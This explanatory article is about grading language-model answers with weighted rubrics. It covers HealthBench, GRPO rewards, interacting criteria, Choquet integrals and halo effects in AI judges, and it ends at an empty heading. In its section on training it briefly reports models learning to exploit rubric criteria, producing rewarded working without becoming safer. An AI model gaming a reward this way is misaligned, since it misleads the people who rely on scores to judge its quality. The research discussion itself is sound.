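# Rubric-based grading of AI outputs when the criteria interact

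## How does a rubric turn separate verdicts into one score?

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics for essays and laboratory reports, and AI developers now use them on a large scale to grade the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots. The grader is then usually another language model, called the AI judge. It decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula combines these verdicts into one score. Developers use the score to compare models on a benchmark (a standard test) or as the reward in training. Scoring is simplest when the value of each criterion is independent of the others. Often, though, the criteria interact, so the value of meeting one depends on whether the answer meets another. For example, a correct dose calculation is worth little in an answer that goes on to recommend a dangerous dose. Researchers disagree about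 how much such interactions distort the final score and how to correct the distortion.

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubrics in AI training, traces rubrics to educational testing, where examiners wanted to depend less on a marker's general impression. A marker who likes an essay tends to give it higher marks for both spelling and argument, a bias known as the halo effect. Examiners hoped that marking each quality separately would reduce this bias and bring different markers' scores closer together.

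Each criterion covers one thing, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care", and usually has a weight, a number of points reflecting its importance. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer with that fault loses the points. Verdicts are normally yes or no, though in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write long research reports, the judge can also give half credit. Some rubrics weight all criteria equally. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, Zheng, Li and colleagues give every case 30 criteria worth one point each, but acknowledge that equal points do not capture how much medical errors differ in severity.

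The usual combining rule, or aggregation, is a weighted sum. Let a rubric have $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_k$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

The score is a fraction. Its numerator is the points the answer has earned minus its penalties, and its denominator is the most points it could have earned, so a faultless answer scores 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this explicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because the arithmetic is visible and happens after the judge has finished.

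The judge can also combine the criteria itself. In whole-rubric scoring, or implicit aggregation, it reads the entire rubric along with the answer and returns a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 10 and tell the judge to consider the criteria "holistically". This removes the need to decide how many points each item is worth, but it also hides how the judge weighed the items. In a rubric-free judgment, the judge sees the question and the answer without any criteria, and either rates the answer or picks the better of two. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version that gives the judge a reference answer for comparison, but no criteria.

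### One rubric and one answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes a complete medical example. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood (metabolic acidosis), with a pH of 7.05, a carbon dioxide pressure of 15 mmHg and a bicarbonate level of 5 mEq/L. His base deficit, which measures how much alkali the blood lacks, is 40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies the deficit by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts), but recommends giving only about 150 because rapid correction has its own dangers. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria.

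| Criterion | Category | What the judge looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate calculation | Essential | Identifies and applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 |
| Safe dosing recommendation | Essential | Clearly recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Partial correction justification | Important | Explains that the first dose corrects only part of the deficit, to avoid the complications of overcorrection | 4 |
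| Step-by-step calculation | Important | Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 makes 780 mEq before turning to the lower, safer dose | 3 |
| Base deficit interpretation | Optional | Says that a deficit of this size means severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 |
| Patient data accuracy | Important | Works the weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values correctly into the explanation | 3 |
| Avoid overcorrection risk | Pitfall | Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection if the patient gets the full calculated amount | −1 |

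Suppose a model states the formula, calculates 780 mEq, and notes that such a large deficit means severe acidosis and calls for care. It then recommends 150 mEq over four hours followed by a new blood test, but doesn't explain why the first dose is so much smaller than the calculated one. It uses only two of the patient's values, the weight and the base deficit.

The judge takes the criteria one at a time. The answer gets 5 points for the formula, 5 for the recommended dose, 3 for writing out the multiplication and 2 for the remark about severity, which makes 15. It gets none of the 4 points for explaining the partial dose, because it gives no reason, and none for patient data, because it leaves out the pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values. The last criterion describes an omission that this answer makes, so the judge marks the criterion as met and the answer loses 1 point. The result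 is 14 out of a possible 22, or 0.64.

Small changes to the formula change that score. The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of all the weights, including the negative weight for the penalty. That sum is 21 here, so the answer scores 0.67 and a faultless one scores slightly above 1. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used different weights. They gave every essential criterion 1.0, every important one 0.7 and every optional one 0.3, and they reworded each pitfall as something the answer should do, worth 0.9. With these weights, the same verdicts give 3.0 out of 5.3, or 0.57. The warning about overcorrection, which previously subtracted 1 point out of 22, now accounts for about a sixth of the available points.

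### HealthBench

The leading example of rubric-based evaluation is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, explains that a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches on Google. Physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The work took 262 physicians and 11 months, which *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites to show how much work it takes to write rubrics by hand.

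Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. These concern critical behaviour, such as sending a user to emergency care, and several physicians checked each one. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, classifies the criteria by what they examine: 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication quality and 4% obedience to instructions. Because so many criteria concern completeness, an answer that includes more information has more chances to score. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes how the successor, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its scores for response length.

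The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grades each criterion in a separate request. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same procedure to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries on a total of 41,180 criteria. To test whether such verdicts are reliable, OpenAI collected 60,896 grades from physicians on the consensus criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This comparison covers only single verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the sum of the verdicts ranks whole answers as a physician would.

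Penalties can push a conversation's score below zero. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe how their company's medical assistant handled one emergency. A clinician reports that a haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and that their blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the answer never directs the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no exact dose and did not tell the clinician to call anyone. It earned 7 points and lost 10, for a score of −3 out of 25, or −0.12.

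Implementations treat that −0.12 differently. Inspect Evals keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues raise every negative score to zero before averaging. Their method gives a dangerous answer the same score as a merely useless one, and it can raise a model's average but never lower it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) states that the average weights all conversations equally, so a case with five criteria counts as much as a case with thirty.

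A rubric lists more than a busy expert would put in a reply, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the answer is wrong. In the original HealthBench results, which Inspect Evals reproduces, physicians writing without AI help scored 0.13. On *ClinConsensus*, physicians' answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average, so Zheng and colleagues treat ten as a reference point for adequate coverage.

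### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. This works best for mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the code. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. A longer rubric extends this method to questions without an answer key, such as what to tell a worried parent.

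The usual algorithm for rubric-based training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If four answers to the bicarbonate question score 8, 14, 14 and 20 points, their average is 14 and their standard deviation is about 4.2, so the adjusted rewards are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the 20-point answer more likely and the 8-point answer less likely, and doesn't push the other two either way. The adjusted reward applies equally to every word of an answer, so a sentence that earned 5 points gets the same reward as the padding next to it, and the model gets no signal about which criteria it met. Gunjal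 and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Before rubrics, developers mostly scored answers to open-ended questions with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It needs a lot of these choices, and it tends to pick up superficial habits, such as giving higher scores to long or neatly formatted text. It also returns only a number, whereas a rubric's standard is written out, so a physician who knows nothing about machine learning can read the seven bicarbonate criteria and object to one of them.

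Separate verdicts also make the judge easier to check. In *Autorubric*, which presents a software framework for this kind of grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a judge assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. Its verdicts on factual accuracy matched the reference labels in 87% of cases. On response length, it caught 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. An overall rating would have hidden this weakness. With separate verdicts, a developer can rewrite the length criterion or stop relying on it.

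The remaining obstacle was cost, and using language models to write the rubrics removed much of it. Gunjal and colleagues used them to produce rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. Models trained with these rubrics did better on HealthBench than models trained on plain ratings out of ten.

### What the sum takes for granted

Gunjal and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained, so that a person or an AI judge can assess it "in isolation". This makes the judge's task manageable and allows HealthBench to send each criterion in a separate request. Adding up the criteria requires a stronger assumption, which *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes as their contributions being "additive and largely independent". Meeting criterion $j$ raises the score by $w_j$ divided by the total of the positive weights, whatever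 the other verdicts are. For example, giving the correct bicarbonate formula adds 5/22 to the score whether the answer recommends 150 mEq or all 780 mEq at once.

The assumption is hard to reconcile with the instructions used to produce the rubric. Under those instructions, the language model labels a criterion essential, and gives it 5 points, if a response is invalid without it. Yet when the points are summed, an answer that omits the safe dose but meets every other criterion still scores 17 out of 22, or 0.77.

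The weighted sum is still the usual choice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls linear aggregation the default, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) observes that most research has focused on writing better criteria, while methods for combining them have barely changed.

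## When can no set of weights express what makes an answer good?

Take one answer in four versions that differ only in which of two criteria they meet. Let $v(a, b)$ be the true value of a version, where $a$ is 1 if it meets the first criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ records the same for the second. The interaction between the two criteria is

$$I = v(1,1) - v(1,0) - v(0,1) + v(0,0)$$

*Interacting criteria in MultiCriteria Decision Making* (Grabisch, 2017) uses this expression for any decision that depends on several criteria. If $I$ is positive, meeting both criteria adds more than the sum of what each adds alone. If it is negative, meeting both adds less. If it is zero, each criterion adds the same amount whether or not the answer meets the other. Suppose an answer with a safe dose is worth 10 if it shows its working and 7 if it doesn't, and an answer with an unsafe dose is worth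 0 either way. Then $I = 10 - 7 - 0 + 0 = 3$.

No weighted sum can produce that 3. Let the two criteria have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let the rest of the answer contribute a fixed amount $c$. Then

$$I = (c + w_1 + w_2) - (c + w_1) - (c + w_2) + c = 0$$

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion changes the score by the same amount regardless of which other criteria the answer meets. This is true for any weights, and dividing by the available points doesn't change it. Limiting the score does, and Ravichandran and colleagues accidentally create an interaction when they raise negative scores to zero. In their haemophilia case, mentioning fluids adds 7 points to an answer that avoids the 10-point penalty but nothing to an answer that incurs it, because −10 and −3 both become 0.

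Some criteria interact so strongly that no set of weights ranks the answers correctly. For example, a confident tone improves a correct answer, because the reader is more likely to act on it, and makes a wrong answer more harmful for the same reason. Suppose a rubric gives confident tone a weight of $w$. If two correct answers differ only in tone, their other points cancel, so the confident one scores higher only if $w > 0$. If two wrong answers differ only in tone, the hesitant one should score higher, which requires $w < 0$. No number satisfies both conditions, and changing the weight for correctness doesn't help, because it cancels in both comparisons. Grabisch gives an example of the same form, in which a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish has no fixed preference between the wines.

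A rubric writer can avoid the contradiction by merging the two criteria into one, such as "sounds confident only where it is correct". But the judge must then check the facts to grade the tone, so the new criterion is harder to assess than either original.

When the interaction is milder, weights can still put the answers mostly in the right order, but the gaps between scores are wrong. With weights of 7 for the safe dose and 3 for the working, the four versions in the dosing example score 10, 7, 3 and 0 instead of 10, 7, 0 and 0. The safe answers still come first, but an unsafe answer that shows its working gets 3 points it shouldn't get. Those points raise a model's average on a benchmark. They also matter in GRPO, where the gap between two scores affects how strongly training favours one answer over the other.

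### Kinds of interaction

A prerequisite is a criterion that an answer must meet before it makes sense to give credit for another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that an answer should get less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Even if a judge correctly finds that the answer uses evidence and that its facts are wrong, a weighted sum doesn't reduce the credit for using evidence.

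Conditional criteria apply only to some answers. Lv and colleagues describe a penalty for leaving out a statement of medical uncertainty. It makes sense for an answer that gives clinical advice, but not for one that only asks how long the fever has lasted. A criterion's wording can leave it unclear whether there is such a condition. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric penalizes answers that don't mention the risks of overcorrection "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". An answer that recommends 150 mEq and says nothing about the risk keeps its point if those words limit the penalty to answers that recommend the full amount, but loses it if they only describe the risk.

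When a criterion is essential, points for easier criteria can still make up for failing it, a problem called compensation. A large enough weight can fix the ranking. In the bicarbonate rubric, the other positive criteria add up to 17 points and the penalty can take away 1, so if the safe dose is worth more than 18 points, every answer with a safe dose outranks every answer without one. But with a weight of 19 the rubric has 36 points, and an answer without the safe dose can still earn 17 of them, a score of 0.47. If such an answer deserves zero, no weight is large enough. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, define a stricter rule, the veto criterion, under which the overall score can never exceed the score on that criterion.

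Redundant criteria interact negatively, because once an answer meets one, meeting the other adds little. The bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula and 3 for showing that 40 × 65 × 0.3 makes 780, so a single line of arithmetic can earn 8 of the 22 points. Grabisch shows in *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making* how this can change a ranking. A school marks mathematics, physics and literature out of 20 and weights them 3, 3 and 2. A student with 18, 16 and 10 averages 15.25 and ranks above a student with 14, 15 and 15, who averages 14.62. If the school wants students without weak subjects, the weighted average puts these two in the wrong order, because it counts scientific talent almost twice. Rubric writers can merge such criteria or reduce their weights.

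Criteria can also conflict, so that meeting one lowers the value of meeting another. In a message to someone whose father has collapsed, a line about possible causes or a line about risk factors might help a little, but both together could delay the instruction to call an ambulance. A weighted sum can trade completeness against brevity at a fixed rate, such as two extra facts for every fifty words, but it can't express a rate that changes as the answer grows, so that the first extra fact helps and the tenth does harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system that goes beyond a plain sum to model relationships including diminishing returns and "synergistic or antagonistic effects".

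### Correlation is a different matter

Two criteria correlate if answers that meet one tend to meet the other, so correlation depends on which answers people or models write. Interaction is calculated from how good the answers are, regardless of how often each one occurs.

Whether two criteria correlate doesn't determine whether they interact. Strong medical models tend both to get the dose right and to ask about allergies, so these criteria probably correlate. But each protects the patient from a separate danger, so a rubric can reasonably give full points for both. Confidence and correctness may hardly correlate in a model that sounds equally sure of everything, but they interact so strongly that no set of weights works.

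Grabisch calls mathematics and physics redundant because students who are good at one are usually good at the other. This reasoning is sound if the marks are evidence of a single underlying ability, since the school learns less from a second, similar mark than from the first. It fails if the school values knowledge of each subject for its own sake. Rubrics contain both kinds of criteria. For example, a clear layout may only be a sign of careful work, but a patient needs the correct dose.

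Two skills can conflict in training and so limit what a model learns to do, even if users value each skill independently of the other. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on strict instruction-following and open-ended creative tasks together, they observed a "seesaw effect" in which overall performance often fell. They suspect that the training objectives conflicted.

### Two answers to the bicarbonate question

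The bicarbonate rubric shows how much an interaction can distort a score. The two answers below were invented for this report to test the weights that Gunjal and colleagues published.

The long answer applies the formula and shows the multiplication. It includes the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values and notes that the large base deficit means severe acidosis, which needs careful treatment. It then recommends giving all 780 mEq over the first four hours and doesn't mention that correcting the acidosis so fast is dangerous. The short answer says only to give about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because a partial correction avoids the complications of overcorrection.

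| Criterion | Long answer: 780 mEq, no warning | Short answer: 150 mEq, with the reason |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bicarbonate calculation | 5 | 0 |
| Safe dosing recommendation | 0 | 5 |
| Partial correction justification | 0 | 4 |
| Step-by-step calculation | 3 | 0 |
| Base deficit interpretation | 2 | 0 |
| Patient data accuracy | 3 | 0 |
| Avoid overcorrection risk | −1 | 0 |
| Total out of 22 | 12 | 9 |

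The long answer recommends more than five times the reference dose and wins 0.55 to 0.41. The result depends partly on how the judge interprets one criterion. The step-by-step item, worth 3 points, requires the calculation "before noting the adjusted dose for safety", but the long answer never adjusts the dose. A strict judge would therefore withhold those points, and the answers would tie at 9 out of 22. Even then, a dangerous recommendation would score as well as the recommended treatment.

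With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the long answer scores 2.7 out of 5.3 and the short one scores 2.6. Under the strict interpretation, the long answer drops to 2.0, so the short one scores higher.

Better weights can fix this comparison. If the safe dose is worth 9 points instead of 5, the short answer wins 13 to 12. But the long answer's 12 points still put it well above a bare instruction to give 780 mEq, which scores −1, although both would give the patient the same amount of bicarbonate. The 13-point difference comes from criteria that deserve credit when the dose is safe, so lowering their weights would also give good answers less credit for showing their work.

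Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. A lecturer marking an exam may want to give credit for the correct formula even if the final recommendation is wrong, and the sum does that well. But if the score is meant to measure how useful an answer is at the bedside, the formula has little value without a safe dose, and may even do harm by making the overdose look carefully considered.

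### Preferential independence

Decision analysts faced this problem long before language models. They often compare complicated options by adding up separate scores. One study for the US Air Force compared 43 concepts for air and space systems on 134 attributes. To find out when such sums make sense, analysts check whether preferences within a group of attributes depend on the levels of the other attributes. If they don't, the group is preferentially independent of the others. If this holds for every group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

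*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates a result from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. An additive value function converts each attribute into a value and adds the values. The "if" half of the theorem relies on technical conditions that finely graded attributes satisfy more easily than yes-or-no verdicts. The "only if" half holds for both, so if even one preference changes with the other criteria, no additive value function can represent the preferences.

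Grabisch's slides illustrate this with four students marked out of 100.

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 90 |

A school might prefer student A to student B because a student who is weak in mathematics should at least be good at physics. It might also prefer student D to student C because a student who is good at mathematics gains more from languages. A and B have the same mathematics mark, so preferring A requires physics to have a larger weight than languages. Preferring D to C requires languages to have the larger weight, so no set of weights can express both preferences.

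Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a rubric writer will find the right sum. In Smith and Dyer's example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a term for consumption. These preferences are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks every life correctly. But if an analyst asks which level of quality, considered alone, is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally say 0.6. On the logarithmic scale used in the correct sum, the halfway point is about 0.45. An analyst who builds every scale from such separate questions and adds up the scores can therefore rank lives wrongly.

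Assigning points to one criterion at a time can rank answers wrongly when the criteria interact. Suppose usefulness is accuracy multiplied by clarity. An answer that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity has a usefulness of 0.09, while one that scores 0.4 for each has a usefulness of 0.16. Adding the scores instead gives 1.0 and 0.8, which ranks the less useful answer higher.

### Weights for groups of criteria

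A rubric can represent interactions by giving weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. The full set of weights is called a capacity, and a formula called the Choquet integral uses it to combine the scores.

Grabisch and Labreuche introduce the method with two criteria scored from 0 to 1. A person is indifferent between an option that scores 1 and 0 and one that scores 0 and 1, but prefers a balanced option that scores 0.4 on both. No weighted sum of these scores agrees. Indifference requires equal weights, say 0.5 each, and then the lopsided options get 0.5 and the balanced one only 0.4. Now let the pair together have a weight of 1 and each criterion alone a weight of 0.3, so that the interaction is $1 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0 = 0.4$. The balanced option has 0.4 of both criteria and gets $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. A lopsided option has one whole criterion and gets 0.3. For an option that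 scores 0.2 and 0.8, the formula splits the scores into layers. Both criteria reach 0.2, and one of them continues for another 0.6:

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.38$$

The same method can reproduce the school's preferences. In Grabisch's solution, mathematics and physics have weights of 0.3 each and languages 0.2. Mathematics and physics together have only 0.4, since they overlap, while languages with either of them have 0.7, and all three have 1. Student A has at least 40 in everything, another 20 in physics and languages, and a final 30 in physics alone:

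$$40 \times 1 + 20 \times 0.7 + 30 \times 0.3 = 63$$

Student B gets 60, C gets 71 and D gets 76, so A beats B and D beats C, as the school wanted.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the score is simply the weight of the group of criteria the answer meets. But a capacity requires choosing 126 weights for seven criteria and more than a billion for 30. Grabisch and Labreuche think allowing interactions only between pairs of criteria is probably the best compromise. This reduces the count to 28 for seven criteria and 465 for 30, which is still a lot for a physician to choose.

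A capacity also can't represent every interaction. By definition, adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight, so a capacity can't make a confident tone count against a wrong answer. The formula still works without this restriction, but then the weights no longer form a capacity. Grabisch and Labreuche describe another failure. A school director judges students by their language skills if they are good at mathematics and by their statistics if they are bad at it. For some sets of marks, the director's choices require the same two group weights to add up to both less than 1 and more than 1.

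### The case for crude sums

Sums may still work well in practice. In 1979 the psychologist Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, defended formulas much cruder than most rubrics. In one example, Dawes used entrance exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how faculty would later rate 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. With statistically fitted weights, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings (1 would be perfect) when tested on students left out of the fitting. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though only 23 of the students had comparable ones.

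Even a two-item formula can do well. In a study of 42 couples, Dawes and a colleague subtracted each couple's number of arguments from the number of times they had sex. The result was negative for all 12 unhappy couples but only two of the 30 happy ones.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. When doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, their overall ratings of severity did not predict survival, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. A rubric divides the work in the same way. Experts choose the criteria, a judge checks them and a formula combines the results.

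According to Dawes, sums work well when each variable has a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value predicts a better outcome whatever the other variables are. A sum can approximate such a relationship even when it isn't additive. Suppose that answers meet each of two criteria half the time, independently, and are good only if they meet both. The criteria interact strongly, yet the number of criteria met has a correlation of 0.82 with whether an answer is good.

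Confident tone breaks Dawes's condition because it makes a correct answer better and a wrong one worse. Even so, a weighted score can lose little accuracy when the set includes both correct and wrong answers. Suppose a confident correct answer is worth 10, a hesitant correct one 8, a hesitant wrong one 2 and a confident wrong one 0, and all four are equally common. A score that ignores tone has a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because correctness accounts for most of the difference between answers.

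Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubrics that label criteria as essential, important or optional. The model trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2% on a subset of HealthBench. Removing the labels gave a score of 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Having many relevant criteria seems to have mattered more than marking their importance. But HealthBench scores are themselves weighted sums, so they can't reveal errors that come from adding up criteria that interact.

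Dawes's argument weakens when someone uses the sum to select answers or train a model. The Oregon correlations measure how well a formula ranks a mixed group of students whose records already existed. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score high because the sum overrates them.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the bicarbonate question, and all of them recommend an overdose of 780 mEq without a warning. The first gives only the formula and scores 4 points. The second also shows the multiplication and scores 7. The third adds the patient's data and scores 10, and the fourth adds the remark about severity and scores 12. The average is 8.25, and GRPO turns the scores into adjusted rewards of about −1.4, −0.4, +0.6 and +1.2. Training therefore makes the most detailed answer more likely, although it is no safer than the others. If the group instead contains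 three copies of the 12-point answer and the short, safe 9-point one, the safe answer gets −1.7 and the others get +0.6 each. A safe answer with full working would score 22, well above the rest, but the model can only learn from such an answer if it sometimes writes one.

Training can also destroy the correlations that make a crude sum work. Among ordinary answers, those that show careful working probably recommend safe doses more often, so points for the working are indirect evidence of a good answer. Once the working earns a reward, a model can learn to produce it without getting better at choosing doses. Lv and colleagues similarly argue that undeserved credit shapes what the model learns rather than simply averaging out during training. Huang and colleagues saw models quickly learn to exploit specific criteria, particularly in early training stages that focused on only a few abilities.

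## Do AI judges score the criteria independently of one another?

A weighted sum works best when each verdict depends only on its own criterion. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question sets out its arithmetic clearly but never explains why the first dose is so small. A judge impressed by the arithmetic might also award the 4 points for the explanation, giving the answer 7 points when it deserves 3.

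This is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in people's ratings in 1920. It can start from a single verdict, as it does here, or from a general impression. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues and Hu and colleagues reported related effects in AI judges. The usual precaution is to send each criterion to the judge in a separate call, as HealthBench does.

### Why correlated scores don't prove a halo

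The most obvious sign of a halo is that a judge's scores on different criteria rise and fall together. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four AI judges compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, giving all five verdicts in one reply. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse because the five criteria behave almost like one.

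But good answers tend to be good in several ways, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate across criteria. The answers in this comparison came from models ranging from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. GPT-4's answers are presumably better on almost every criterion, which would produce high correlations even without a halo effect. The same judges might separate the criteria better on answers of similar quality.

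*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper led by Feuer, found a less complete collapse in 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on the same benchmark. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between scores. Correctness, completeness and style depended strongly on one factor, "Quality", with loadings of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is complete dependence. Conciseness and safety hardly depended on it. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a separate "Accuracy" factor.

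If one general impression (a halo effect) drove all the scores, the scores on the five criteria should also predict the judge's overall verdict. They explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but at most 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek's verdicts were either very noisy or based on something outside the rubric, so a halo effect alone does not explain them.

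### How to measure a halo once quality is removed

A better test first removes the part of each score that the overall quality of the work explains. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for AI essay graders with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exam marks. The model estimates a quality $\theta_n$ for each essay, a severity $\alpha_j$ for each judge and a difficulty $\delta_d$ for each criterion. From these it predicts how likely the judge is to give mark $k$ rather than the mark just below it:

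$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\rho_r$ allows for differences between repeated runs, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to mark $k$. The prediction gives an expected score for every essay, judge and criterion. The standardized residual is the actual score minus this expected score, divided by the expected spread.

Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points for grammar and 120 for argument, but the judge gives 160 for each. Both residuals are positive. If this judge's grammar and argument residuals tend to have the same sign across many essays, they correlate, and overall quality can't be the reason. Five criteria make ten such pairs, and the judge's residual halo is the average of their correlations.

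Residual halo still does not prove bias, because the model gives each essay a single level of quality, while real writers have uneven skills. If a student's spelling and grammar are both better than the rest of the essay, even a perfect judge's scores for those two criteria will have positive residuals.

### Twelve AI judges and 977 essays

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Markers on public correction websites had already scored these essays. The official rubric has five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40. The second set had 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 essay-scoring competition. Two trained people had marked these essays independently.

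Twelve models from four developers scored every Brazilian essay three times. Each reply contained all five marks and was limited to 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the marks. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable during the study, so only the other eleven scored the English essays. The audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

| Judge | Residual halo | Correlation with human total | Average difference from human total, out of 1,000 |
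|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.49 | 0.50 | −23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.50 | +30 |
| Nova Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 | −63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.49 | −55 |
| Nova Lite | 0.25 | 0.47 | −148 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.55 | −127 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.53 | −189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 | −137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.53 | −40 |
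| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.15 | 0.51 | −101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.51 | −56 |

The judges' raw scores on the five competencies had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, but the mean residual halo was 0.264, so essay quality accounted for much of the apparent connection between the scores. A judge's agreement with the human totals is a poor guide to its residual halo. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human totals almost equally well, but Nova 2 Lite had more than three times the residual halo.

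The judges also differed widely in severity, with a gap of 219 points between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Uniform harshness has little effect on GRPO training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any constant shift. A halo effect varies from answer to answer, so subtracting the average doesn't remove it.

It also makes a total less reliable. Suppose the residuals are all errors of the same size. If they were independent, adding five marks would give a total with 5 times the error variance of one mark. With an average correlation of $r$, the factor is $5 + 20r$, or about 10.3 for $r = 0.264$. The errors partly add up instead of cancelling out, so the five marks are only as informative as

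$$\frac{5}{1 + 4r} = \frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.264} \approx 2.4$$

independent ones. This is a pessimistic estimate, since some of the shared residual may reflect real skills that go together.

### Are AI judges worse than people?

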